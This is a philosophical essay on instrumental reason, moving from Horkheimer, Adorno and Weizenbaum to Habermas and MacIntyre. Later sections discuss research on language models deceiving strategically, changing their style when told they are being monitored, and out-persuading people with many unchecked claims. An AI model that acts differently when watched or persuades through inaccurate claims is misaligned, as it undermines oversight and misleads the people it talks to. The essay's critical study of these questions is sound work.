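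Shea reports a dilemma that the philosopher Georg Lohmann raises for Horkheimer. If Horkheimer's criticism of instrumental reason rests on a metaphysical truth, he is wrong to say that metaphysics is finished. If it rests on nothing, it only expresses his dislike of modern life. Jürgen Habermas made the related charge that a total critique of reason contradicts itself. Shea thinks Horkheimer could have escaped the dilemma by keeping to his earlier method, which treated principles as provisional and aimed to reduce suffering. In Shea's view, he instead came to treat the idea that concepts never fully match their objects as a timeless truth, and so produced another metaphysics.

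Horkheimer and Adorno do not think their criticism requires abandoning reason. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) points out that they wanted to prepare for a "positive conception of enlightenment" free of blind domination. Their best reply to the objection is that one can recognise an injustice without a complete theory of justice. They say that concepts allow people not only to control things but also to measure the distance that perpetuates injustice. Suppose a country's constitution promises equality before the law, but poor defendants wait two years for a trial and rich ones wait two months. A critic can show that the country is breaking its promise without deriving equality from the nature of the universe.

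Yamamoto (2025), in *The Formation and Development of M. Horkheimer's Critical Theory*, emphasises the role of language. On this reading, Horkheimer thought that language made it possible to criticise instrumental reason, and that philosophy should try to make names fit things. If officials call the delays "equal treatment", the critic can object that the name is false.

This is a good way to criticise a society that professes decent ideals. But the country could also remove the inconsistency by deleting equality from its constitution. And if a government professed racial supremacy but enforced it half-heartedly, a critic who only compared ideals with practice could equally demand stricter enforcement. The method therefore needs a way to tell which ideals are worth keeping.

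In his essays of the 1930s, Horkheimer says that the human striving for happiness is a natural fact that needs no justification, so a critic could side with the ideals that would relieve suffering. Most people would accept this starting point, but the poisoner would not, at least where her enemy is concerned, and Horkheimer could not prove her wrong. Shea notes that in the same period Horkheimer wrote that morality cannot be grounded by intuition or argument. This leaves him closer to Weber than his later criticism suggests.

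## Is the critique about what reason is or about how societies use it?

Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint about instrumental reason has two readings. On the descriptive reading, modern institutions have narrowed reasoning to the choice of means. On the normative reading, reasoning that deals only with means falls short of what reason is. Sympathetic readers often accept both, but the claims need different kinds of support.

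Suppose a hospital starts to rate its wards by how quickly they send patients home. Staff at the weekly meeting used to ask whether an old man should go back to an empty flat. Now they discuss only how to free the bed by Friday. The descriptive reading needs many cases like this, with evidence that the meetings used to be different and that the change is typical. Horkheimer made this harder to establish by conceding that reason had never really directed society. He can still say that people once expected an answer when they asked what an institution was for, but that claim needs evidence of what they expected as well as what they did.

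Establishing the normative reading requires an argument that reason can judge ends, of the kind Kant and Parfit tried to give. It also requires an argument that someone who never judges ends is reasoning badly and not just being unkind. Minutes of hospital meetings could not establish this reading.

The descriptive reading can be true even if the normative one is false. A follower of Hume could agree that the staff no longer ask what would be good for the old man, but say that in the earlier meetings they had compared their feelings about him and used reason to work out what would happen to him at home. On his view, the hospital has stopped consulting those feelings, which may be cruel, but reason has not lost any power. The normative reading could also be true without the descriptive one, since a person who thought only about means might still be a defective reasoner in a town where every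 committee argued about ends.

An institution can also limit what people discuss without limiting what they think about. For example, a nurse who says nothing at the meeting may still worry about the old man afterwards.

### What Horkheimer and Adorno thought

*Eclipse of Reason* contains much support for a social explanation. In passages that the Institute for Social Ecology collects, Horkheimer attributes the change to a world of means to "the historical development of the methods of production". He also says that the human appetite for unlimited power comes from the structure of society, not directly from human nature.

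These passages explain why people came to reason only about means, but other passages imply that such reasoning is defective. Horkheimer writes of a "disease of reason" and ends the book with the sentence "denunciation of what is currently called reason is the greatest service reason can render". That sentence makes sense only if reason is more than what people currently call reason. Adorno says that what educated people deplore as too much rationality is really too little, because the means of control have grown at the expense of their goal, a rational human order. So Horkheimer and Adorno accepted both readings.

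Interpreters disagree about what Horkheimer and Adorno thought had corrupted reason. Habermas, their former student, accused them of a "boundless skepticism toward reason". On the interpretation he made influential, they held that human beings cannot avoid dominating nature, that this corrupts reason as such, and that people then come to dominate one another. The Institute for Social Ecology's essay reverses the order, arguing that societies built on domination corrupted reason and that a society without domination could have a better kind of reason.

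*Dialectic of Enlightenment* contains support for both readings. One passage finds the first signs of reason's disease in human prehistory, and the chapter on Juliette mentions the "identity of domination and reason". But the sentence just before that phrase imagines a humanity that no longer needs to distort things because it is no longer distorted itself. The book also calls the free market both the current form of reason and "the power which ruined reason", and reason could not have been ruined if it had been bad from the start. The essay admits that its interpretation is one-sided and that the book flatly contradicts itself on several crucial questions. Still, this interpretation fits better with Horkheimer and Adorno's hope for a positive conception of enlightenment.

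That interpretation has two problems, however. Horkheimer and Adorno trace domination back to the earliest societies, so nobody can point to a period in which reason was healthy. And even if domination does cause people to reason only about means, calling this "corruption" assumes that it is a worse way to reason, which needs a separate argument.

### How Horkheimer's target changed

Horkheimer did not always blame reason itself. Yamamoto traces how his target changed, beginning in 1931, when he became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt and wanted philosophers to work with economists, sociologists, historians and psychologists. By 1937, in the essay "Traditional and Critical Theory", he had come to think that the division of labour among specialists was part of the problem, because specialists treated people as fixed facts and lost sight of people's ability to change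 society. One specialist might count the unemployed in a town and another measure their mood, without either asking what the unemployed could do about their situation.

At this stage, Horkheimer was criticising a way of building theories that treated a system as complete and outside history. He found it in both metaphysics and positivism, the view that only science gives knowledge. He still thought that the sciences could help to create a rational society if they corrected this mistake. In an essay of 1941–42 he argued that reason itself had become a mere tool, though Yamamoto thinks he still trusted reason at that point. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Adorno said they had lost confidence in the established disciplines, and they looked for the origin of modern barbarism in enlightened thought.

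Scholars disagree about how sharp this break was. Habermas thinks Horkheimer abandoned his earlier project. Alex Demirović agrees that the collaboration between disciplines had failed, but he regards *Dialectic of Enlightenment* as a product of the same theoretical effort. Gerhard Schweppenhäuser thinks Horkheimer distanced himself from Marx in 1941, when he realised that Marx's economics also originated in bourgeois thought, but never lost interest in the contradictions of society. Yamamoto concludes that Horkheimer changed his target but always wanted to preserve the "historical subject", meaning people who can understand their society and change it.

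If Yamamoto's chronology is right, the descriptive reading better fits the essays of the 1930s, in which Horkheimer complains that organised science neglects questions scientists could investigate, while the normative reading fits the books of the 1940s. A reader who thinks Horkheimer never explained what objective reason could establish may still accept much of his earlier criticism.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

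Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany with his family in 1936, applied the critique to AI. Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. It disturbed him that people responded to it as if it understood them, and that some psychiatrists took it seriously. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) includes a chapter called "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason".

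One of his examples is about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, they did not think a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. The scientists could evidently judge ends, since they thought the bombing was wrong, but they expected officials to listen only to a proposal about means. The story is therefore good evidence of how a government took advice, which supports the descriptive reading, but it does not show that the scientists' reason was defective.

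Weizenbaum contrasts deciding, which a computer can do because it is calculation, with choosing, which requires judgement. Suppose a court's rule for burglary is six months in prison plus three for each previous conviction. A computer can decide that a boy with two convictions should get 6 + 2 × 3 = 12 months. A judge who asks whether a year in prison would be just for this boy, and is prepared to answer for the sentence, is choosing. Whoever wrote the rule also made a choice, which is easy to forget once a computer is applying the rule.

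One might object that the judge is also calculating, by a rule too complicated for anyone to write down. In answer, Weizenbaum grants in the book that he sees no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argues that a computer would learn about the world through different experiences from ours, so its intelligence would always be alien to us in some human affairs.

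In a passage quoted in *Joseph Weizenbaum* (Capurro, 2022), he also concludes that the limits on using computers concern what we ought to do, not what computers can do. Since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, we ought not to give them "tasks that demand wisdom". This argument is weaker than the one about alien intelligence, because it would no longer apply if somebody learned how to make a wise computer. If computers must always be alien to us, we could never safely give them certain tasks, however much they improved.

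### The replies

Several scientists criticised the book in 1976. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, accurately described the book's subject as the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, took one of the book's main points to be that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that he had nowhere limited the computer's reasoning power. He said his main point, if there was just one, was that no single way of seeing the world, whether scientific, religious, political or computational, is enough to understand it.

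Two days later, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, disputed the claim that a computer's different experience must prevent it from understanding us. He wrote that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that understanding people takes less sensory experience than one might expect. But people who are deaf and blind still have human bodies, grow up among other people and have felt hungry and lonely, so the example does not show that a computer could do without all of that. Heylighen's argument that language models absorb human values from text would be a better reply, though a program might learn what people value without valuing it too.

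McCarthy also objected to blaming rationality for bad results. If the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, the fault lies in the assumptions. This is a strong reply to the normative reading, and Hume would have agreed with it, but it does not answer the descriptive reading. If officials will consider only how effective a weapon is, calling this a wrong assumption does not explain why the institution keeps making it.

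The Stanford geneticist Lederberg complained in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that it was difficult to discuss policy with someone who categorically rejected instrumental reason in human affairs. He had a point, because Weizenbaum was himself reasoning about means and effects when he predicted that governments would use automatic speech recognition to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum can avoid the objection by opposing only the "imperialism" in his chapter title, the assumption that no other kind of reasoning counts. His answer to McCarthy suggests that this was his view.

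Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum more than his tone suggests. He thought compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of being human, which machines are unlikely to have, and he wanted people to keep responsibility for moral decisions. He added that we should make equally sure that human leaders deserve our trust on the same grounds. This is a useful warning, because someone can live a human life, as the poisoner has, without becoming wise.

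He was less persuaded that a mechanical view of human beings leads to atrocities. The most savage tyrants he knew of, including the Nazis, believed in a special life force and thought their own people had more than an equal share of it. He is probably right about those beliefs, but they do not rule out a version of the descriptive reading, because an official might serve a fanatical cause while thinking only about train timetables.

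### Is the limit moral or technical?

Weizenbaum says that computers should not do certain jobs, whatever their abilities. Benjamin Kuipers (1976), who worked at MIT's AI laboratory, reached much the same practical conclusion in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, but on technical rather than moral grounds. He pointed out that social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist must share with a patient, or a judge with the people in court. An intelligent computer would be unsuitable for such work, he argued, because an enormous cultural gulf would separate it from us.

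If a computer came to share enough of our culture to sentence people exactly as the best judges do, Kuipers's objection would disappear. He also insisted, though, that a human must be responsible for whatever a machine does, at least until we know what it would mean for the machine to take responsibility. Weizenbaum could still object that nobody had chosen the sentence. But a defendant might reasonably prefer a fair sentence that nobody chose to an unfair one chosen by a judge, so Weizenbaum would have to explain why the choice matters so much.

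He does explain this for psychotherapy. He thinks that treatment by a computer would necessarily encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that it could not be a cure in any sufficiently broad sense. He compares it with lobotomy, brain surgery that "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. They are closer on this point than they seem, because McCarthy makes a judgement about what treatment is for when he requires a cure to preserve the personality. A program that only reduced symptoms would do so without that judgement.

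Lederberg doubted that patients were as confused about ELIZA as Weizenbaum feared. He thought some might find it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves, much as people gain insight from a book, and that researchers could test whether it helped. It seems right to test Weizenbaum's claim about self-image too, since it is a prediction about patients, and researchers could ask them about their self-image as well as their symptoms. McCarthy thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, so in 1976 he and Weizenbaum disagreed mostly about whether it was wrong to try.

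Weizenbaum wrote a reply to Lederberg too, but withdrew it that September because Lederberg had revised his review.

### Which reading bears on intelligence

The descriptive reading supports a warning about institutions. A hospital that discusses only how to free beds will probably buy software that frees beds, and it may employ nobody whose job is to ask whether patients should go home. Better software would make this problem worse. But the warning does not imply that the software is unintelligent or irrational, and it would still be sound if Hume were right about reason.

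The normative reading bears on the concept of intelligence only with a further premise. If reason includes judging ends, software that cannot judge them lacks part of reason, but it lacks part of intelligence only if intelligence includes everything that belongs to reason. Weizenbaum's book does not support that premise. He takes the separate-virtue view, allowing a computer unlimited intelligence while denying that anyone knows how to make it wise.

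Weizenbaum told McCarthy that the whole book was an attack on "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power", a phrase McCarthy said he did not understand. Weizenbaum may have meant the habit of measuring how well people reason by how much they can get done. If so, he would have objected to Legg and Hutter's later definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. But they could reply that they were defining one ability, and that leaving wisdom out of the definition does not deny its importance.

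Weizenbaum came closer to the conceptual claim in a later article for The New York Review of Books about a Japanese project to build intelligent computers. He wrote that the project's ambition depended on one's standard of intelligent performance. By the standard Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had used twenty-five years earlier, not much remained to be done. But if words like "judgment" and "reason" had their usual meanings, the prospects for anything like full success were very dim. Here he relies on the ordinary meanings of these words, which neither the history of institutions nor a theory of reason can establish.

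## Habermas on communicative and strategic action

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who had worked as Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, thought that Horkheimer and Adorno had condemned reason so thoroughly that they had nothing left to criticise it with. If all reasoning serves domination, so does the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no more reason to trust it than to trust what it criticises. Habermas called this a performative contradiction, in which the act of making a claim conflicts with what is claimed, as when someone says in English that they cannot speak a word of English.

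Horkheimer and Adorno could reply that they were only borrowing their opponents' standards to show where those standards lead, as sceptics do. But they also wanted readers to believe that domination is wrong and that a better society is possible, and borrowed standards could not establish either claim. They have a better defence if they meant only that societies built on domination had corrupted reason, because some reasoning might then have escaped the corruption.

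Habermas did not try to restore objective reason, as an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books points out, but turned to language instead. Modern philosophers had usually imagined a single thinker facing a world of objects, who can form beliefs about the objects and act on them. On that picture, reason looks like an ability to know things and make use of them. But people also have to coordinate with each other, and they do this largely by talking. Habermas (1984), in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, looks for a fuller kind of reason in the way people give and ask for reasons when they talk. (The German edition appeared in 1981.)

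### Influence and agreement

Weber classified actions by what guides the individual. Habermas also asks how people fit their actions together, and distinguishes:

- Instrumental action, in which someone works on things to get a result, such as clearing snow off a frozen lake in order to skate.
- Strategic action, in which someone influences other people to get a result. A skater might pay the other skaters to leave, threaten them or trick them.
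- Communicative action, in which people coordinate by seeking an agreement that each can accept for reasons. Skaters and hockey players might agree that hockey should be in the mornings, because small children come to skate after lunch.

People who act communicatively still have aims of their own. The hockey players want the ice, but they pursue it through an agreement that the skaters are free to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas once defined communicative action so strictly that participants could have no aim except to understand each other and agree. He later required only that they pursue this aim "without reservation", whatever else they want.

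Habermas also tends to describe strategic action as selfish. Joseph Heath, Uwe Steinhoff and other critics object that it need not be. A woman who tricks a drunken friend into handing over his car keys is acting strategically for his sake. Elster made a similar complaint about Weber's instrumentally rational actor, and both objections seem right.

An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Habermas's distinction to Aristotle's contrast between making and acting. But unlike Aristotle's practically wise person, people who act communicatively don't have to be good. For example, two thieves can be open with each other while they agree on how to rob a bank.

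Habermas accepts that people will sometimes act strategically. In modern societies, markets and bureaucracies coordinate millions of people through money and power, so people don't have to discuss everything. He objects when these systems take over parts of life that depend on people understanding each other. He could accept that a hospital needs a budget, for example, and still object if its staff could no longer ask whether an old man should go back to an empty flat. This gives the Frankfurt School's social criticism a more specific target than reason as a whole.

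### One warning, three claims

Habermas thinks that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three "validity claims", usually without stating them. Suppose a man on the bank calls to a skater, "The ice is thin!"

- He claims that what he says is true. She could answer that she drilled a hole this morning and the ice is a foot thick.
- He claims that it is right for him to say it, given the norms that apply between them. She could answer that she is the lake warden and he has no business ordering her off.
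- He claims to be sincere. She could answer that he doesn't believe it himself and only wants the lake to himself.

The man implicitly guarantees that he could support his warning if she challenged it. He might point to a crack, or explain that anyone may warn a person in danger. His sincerity is harder to prove by argument, but she can judge it by whether he goes skating once she has left. If she accepts all three claims, they have reached an understanding.

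Habermas therefore answers Weber that people can reason about whether something is right, as well as about whether it is true or will work. He thinks people can test their norms by asking what reasons others could accept, though he doesn't offer a list of correct ends. The thieves' agreement fails this test once the bank's customers have a say.

The number of claims is open to doubt. Dorschel points out that people also reject remarks for their volume or style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no argument in Habermas that rules out a fourth claim. Heath's objection is more damaging. He thinks that perhaps only the claim to truth is part of what an utterance means. Someone can understand the sentence "You ought to give a tenth of your income to the church" without knowing how anyone would justify it or accepting any reason to pay. Habermas wants the commitments people make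 in speaking to carry over into what they do, but if they can understand a norm without accepting it, understanding alone will not bind them.

### Why a lie needs honest speakers

Suppose now that the man on the bank believes the ice is thick and wants the skater to leave. He calls out the same words, and she goes home. Habermas argues that strategic speech of this kind depends on communicative speech, roughly as follows:

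1. The lie works only if the skater takes it for an ordinary warning.
2. To take it that way, she must understand what he is claiming and believe that he is sincere.
3. She would have no reason to believe this if people did not usually mean such warnings.
4. So the lie depends on a practice of sincere warnings.
5. Sincere warnings do not depend on lies, because people could warn each other even if nobody ever lied.
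6. So the strategic use of language is "parasitic" on its use to reach understanding.

Most commentators think Habermas fails to prove this. One problem is how he uses J. L. Austin's distinction between what people do in saying something, such as warning, and what they bring about by saying it, such as frightening someone away. Habermas ties the first to seeking agreement and the second to strategic action from the start, so he comes close to assuming his conclusion.

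The argument also may not cover open threats. A robber who says "Your wallet or I shoot" hides nothing and asks for no trust, since his gun makes the threat believable. His victim still has to understand the words, and critics disagree about what understanding them involves. Steinhoff thinks communicative rationality reduces to instrumental rationality. Heath argues that instrumental reasoning cannot explain how people use language at all, which would support Habermas's conclusion for a different reason.

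But even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the practice as a whole depends on sincerity, not that every speaker must be sincere. Suppose twenty people each call out one warning every winter, and one of them always lies. Skaters would still be wise to heed every warning, since nineteen in twenty are sincere, so the liar could keep deceiving them. If fifteen of the twenty lied, skaters would probably stop listening, and the lies would stop working.

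Kant would object that the liar makes an exception for himself, but that objection requires a moral principle as well as a fact about language. Habermas also claims that societies like ours have no substitute for language in coordinating what people do. That makes a good deal of honest speech necessary for a society, but some people can still lie.

Habermas can reply that the liar has made a claim by speaking, and that others may hold him to it. This is true, but the liar may not care. When a poisoner hands her enemy a drink and tells him it will help him sleep, she gives him the right to ask what is in it, but she has a convincing answer ready. She understands what counts as a reason and can foresee which reasons he will accept, so she has what Habermas calls communicative competence. If her reasoning is defective, it is because she uses this competence only to get her way, and Habermas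 would need a further argument to show that this is irrational as well as wrong.

### Can a machine learn to give reasons without being committed to them?

Language models learn from text in which people make claims and defend them, so they learn the practice that liars exploit. It is less clear whether learning this practice commits the models to anything.

In Habermas's terms, a chatbot's words carry a guarantee that the program may be unable to give. If being committed to a claim means that others may fairly demand a justification, someone may owe a justification for what a chatbot tells people, though perhaps not the chatbot itself. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) separates communicative competence from epistemic agency, roughly the standing of someone who can know things and answer for them. On this account, people can complete an act of communication by interpreting a text, whatever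 happened inside the system that produced it. A fluent false answer then lacks the entitlement that a knowledgeable speaker would have, and the people who deploy the system are accountable for it.

Being committed could also mean being disposed to follow the reasons one gives. Training on human text does not obviously produce this disposition. People write advertisements, propaganda and speeches for the defence as well as honest arguments, and a system that learned from all of them could learn to argue for any conclusion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that developers can reward models directly for persuading readers, and that models do not face the social and reputational consequences that discourage human liars. Even if models absorb human values from text, as Heylighen claims, they might absorb the skill of arguing more thoroughly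 than the value of honesty. A model might still acquire the disposition, for example if developers rewarded it for withdrawing claims it could not support.

It is also controversial whether models have beliefs or intentions, so ordinary definitions of lying are hard to apply to them. Jones and Bergen therefore define strategic deception by what a system does. A system deceives strategically if it can produce true statements when it has an incentive to, but produces false ones when the incentives favor them. Researchers can test for this by changing the incentives. A model that makes up a historical date regardless of the incentives may mislead people, but it is not deceiving them strategically.

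### Word choice under observation

Two recent studies apply Habermas's theory to language models. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious. In each debate, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exchanged messages for ten rounds. The researchers varied only the information about observers in the instructions and ran 20 debates with each version.

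They measured lexical variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "The ice is thin and the lake is deep" has nine words, seven of them different, so its score is 7/9, or about 0.78. The table gives the average rise in this score from the first round of a debate to the last, and the average message length.

| What the instructions stated | Rise in lexical variety | Characters per message |
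|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that the models showed "functional strategic action", a change of style to suit the expected audience. They do not claim that the models are conscious or have intentions.

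The results support less than the paper's title suggests. The instructions made a difference overall (p = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last versions in the table differed significantly from each other in lexical variety. The differences between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, and between human and automated observers, could be due to chance. A second run of four of the versions gave almost the same averages, which makes the pattern more credible. But longer texts tend to repeat more words, so comparing passages of equal length would be better.

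Even a large and reliable difference in lexical variety would not show strategic orientation. A doctor uses different words with a patient than with a colleague, and she may be trying to make herself understood to both. For Habermas, whether an action is communicative or strategic depends on the speaker's aim, and the same words can serve either aim. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that the models discussed the same philosophical positions at a similar level in every version, and that they used more numbered lists and headings under observation. It would be more worrying if a model had defended one conclusion when told there were observers and the opposite when told there were none.

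*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) assesses moves in courtroom cross-examination by their strategic effects, which is closer to what Habermas means by strategic action. An evasive answer that protected a witness's story, for example, would count in his favour. But effects do not reveal aims either, since an honest witness may help his own side just by telling the truth.

### Counting signs of trust

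Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, studied ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. They had three older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, each reply to 13,504 posts on social and political subjects. They compared these replies with 7,254 comments by people who had changed the poster's view.

Automatic classifiers then checked each text for nine "social dimensions", such as knowledge, trust, support and conflict. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with words like "I understand your perspective", but successful human comments seldom did. The successful comments had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than unsuccessful ones, while the models' replies had 47 per cent lower odds than the successful comments.

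The researchers also showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. In 83 per cent of cases, most of the crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. However, they were guessing how someone else would react, and the original posters never saw the model's replies.

These nine dimensions differ from Habermas's validity claims. A reply can convey knowledge in the classifier's sense even if it is false, and "I understand your perspective" counts as a sign of trust even if the writer is insincere. Dönmez and Falenska also ended each post with the words "You have one chance to change my view", which gave the models the goal of influencing someone. The study therefore shows that the models could produce friendly language that readers expected to work, but not whether the models were seeking agreement.

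### Better persuaders than the experts

The best evidence that AI systems are skilled at influencing people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 written conversations with frontier AI models or human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

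In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first two, AI moved them about 14 points further than a conversation on a neutral subject did. Champion debaters moved them 6 points less than AI, even with preparation and cash prizes of £1,000. Some debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still moved participants about 4 points less than AI did. For professional canvassers, the gap was about 6 points.

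In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants'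 impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The conversations were written and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a speaker in the same room might do better against AI.

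These results fit Habermas's point that strategic speech relies on hearers' good faith, because participants seem to have believed false claims about as readily as true ones. They also illustrate how much persuaders can gain from good faith they haven't earned. But an inaccurate claim is not necessarily insincere, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the models were deceiving anyone.

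The results also do not show whether AI systems are oriented towards agreement in Habermas's sense. The researchers instructed the models to persuade and paid the human experts to do the same, so both aimed to influence people from the start. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Finding that the models used only good arguments would not settle the question, because a barrister may persuade a jury rationally and still care only about winning.

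To learn more about orientation, researchers would have to test whether a model can change its own mind as well as other people's. Suppose a model argues that a town should close a road because children have been hurt there, and someone produces records showing that none have. A speaker seeking agreement based on reasons would withdraw the argument and become less confident that the road should close. If the model instead switched to noise, then fumes, then the cost of repairs, without becoming less confident in its conclusion, it would probably be choosing reasons to suit the conclusion. It might also concede just to win trust, so researchers would need to include cases where conceding would prevent it from achieving its assigned goal.

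## MacIntyre on managerial effectiveness

Like Habermas, Alasdair MacIntyre distinguishes giving people reasons, which they are free to reject, from influencing them by whatever means will work. In *After Virtue* (1981) he claims that modern culture has largely lost this distinction. He connects the loss with emotivism, the theory that moral judgements only express the speaker's feelings or preferences. If emotivism were true, moral argument would be one more way of getting people to do what one wants. MacIntyre thinks emotivism is false as a theory of what moral words mean but accurate about how people now use them.

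MacIntyre's main example is the manager. DBU's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a course outline, explains that he uses "character" for a social role that gives a culture one of its moral ideals, and that he also discusses the rich aesthete and the therapist. Wray-Bliss quotes his phrase that the manager "treats ends as given, as outside his scope". The manager is concerned with technique, such as how to turn investment into profits. MacIntyre takes this picture from Weber. Since the manager does not claim to know which ends are good, his authority has to rest on his effectiveness.

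MacIntyre argues that managerial effectiveness is not morally neutral, because it includes manipulating people, and that managers do not have the expertise they claim. These charges are in some tension, since someone who cannot control people cannot be very good at manipulating them. MacIntyre accepts this and says the manipulation mostly fails, though people still suffer from the attempts.

### Are means neutral?

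In an extract on the website For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre objects to the usual view that a manager's effectiveness is separate from whether his aims are good. On that view, effectiveness is like Aristotle's cleverness, which can serve any aim. MacIntyre argues that effectiveness belongs to a way of life in which finding means largely consists in making other people compliant.

Suppose a foreman needs twenty volunteers for a night shift. He could explain that the factory has a large order and will pay extra, and leave the workers to decide. Or he could start a rumour that anyone who refuses will be the first to lose their job. If effectiveness is his only standard, he has no reason to prefer the explanation unless it works better. If he refuses to spread the rumour out of decency, he is applying another standard as well.

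MacIntyre is therefore right about managers who care only about results. But not all management involves manipulation. For example, a manager can move the spare parts closer to the machines without manipulating anyone.

MacIntyre also has an argument that does not depend on manipulation. Beadle and Moore (2006), in *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation*, find it in his work of the 1970s, when he also took part in a project with executives from the electrical power industry. Before a manager can calculate which option is best, he has to make decisions that the calculation cannot settle: which options to consider, how to compare goods that have no common measure, which effects to include and how far ahead to look.

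For example, a power company might consider a filter that costs 10 million dollars and would prevent a million dollars' worth of illness in the town each year. The filter loses 5 million over five years and gains 10 million over twenty. If the company counts only its own costs, the filter loses 10 million over any period. Putting a higher value on a child's asthma might reverse the five-year result. An analyst who reports that the filter is inefficient has, perhaps without noticing, taken a position on how far ahead to look, whose costs to count and how to value illness.

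MacIntyre (1979), in *Social Science Methodology as the Ideology of Bureaucratic Authority*, gives a larger example. On the usual view of industry, people work in order to consume, so workers, managers and investors share an interest in producing as much as possible. On a rival view, which he traces to Aristotle, rational activity matters most in human life, and people consume in order to be active. On the first view, a faster but duller assembly line is an improvement, but on the second it may be a loss. A manager who installs it to "raise efficiency" has already chosen the first view.

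This argument seems right, and it applies to almost any choice of means that affects several things people care about. But it does not show that anyone reasons badly about means, since two companies with different utility functions could calculate equally well.

### The expertise that managers claim

In passages reprinted in Education State's *Management, Research & Masquerades* (2016), MacIntyre calls managerial effectiveness a moral fiction. He suggests that when a manager acts and the desired result follows, it is often as if a clergyman had prayed for rain just before a drought happened to end. MacIntyre does not doubt that there are experts on the biochemistry of insulin or on antique furniture. His argument against managers is roughly this:

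1. Managers justify their power by claiming that they can reliably produce results in organisations.
2. To do this, they would need law-like generalisations, which state that whenever one type of event happens, another will follow.
3. Social science has not discovered any. Social scientists tolerate counterexamples to their generalisations and cannot say exactly when they hold.
4. Nor could it discover the kind that managers need, because human affairs are unpredictable in ways that no research could remove.
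5. So managers lack the knowledge that would justify their power.

MacIntyre supports the fourth step with four sources of unpredictability:

- Radical invention. Nobody in the Stone Age could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because to describe a wheel well enough to predict it would have been to invent it. (MacIntyre borrows this example from Karl Popper.)
- Decisions that people have not yet made. A director who is still deciding whether to close a factory cannot predict her own decision, or anything that depends on it, such as rents in the town. A colleague might predict it for her, but he cannot predict the effects of decisions that he himself has yet to make.
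- The game-like character of social life. People try to be unpredictable to their opponents. In his 1979 essay, MacIntyre describes how the Prussian General Staff turned Frederick the Great's methods into rules, which Napoleon understood and broke when he defeated them at Jena. In 1861 the Union generals knew what Napoleon would have done, and Lee, who knew that they knew, did something else.
- Pure chance. William III of England died after his horse stumbled, supposedly on a molehill. No theory of monarchy could have predicted that.

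MacIntyre accepts that human life is partly predictable. People keep to timetables, statistical patterns persist, and natural and social conditions limit what anyone can do. He compares the generalisations of social science to proverbs, which are often true although nobody can list all the exceptions.

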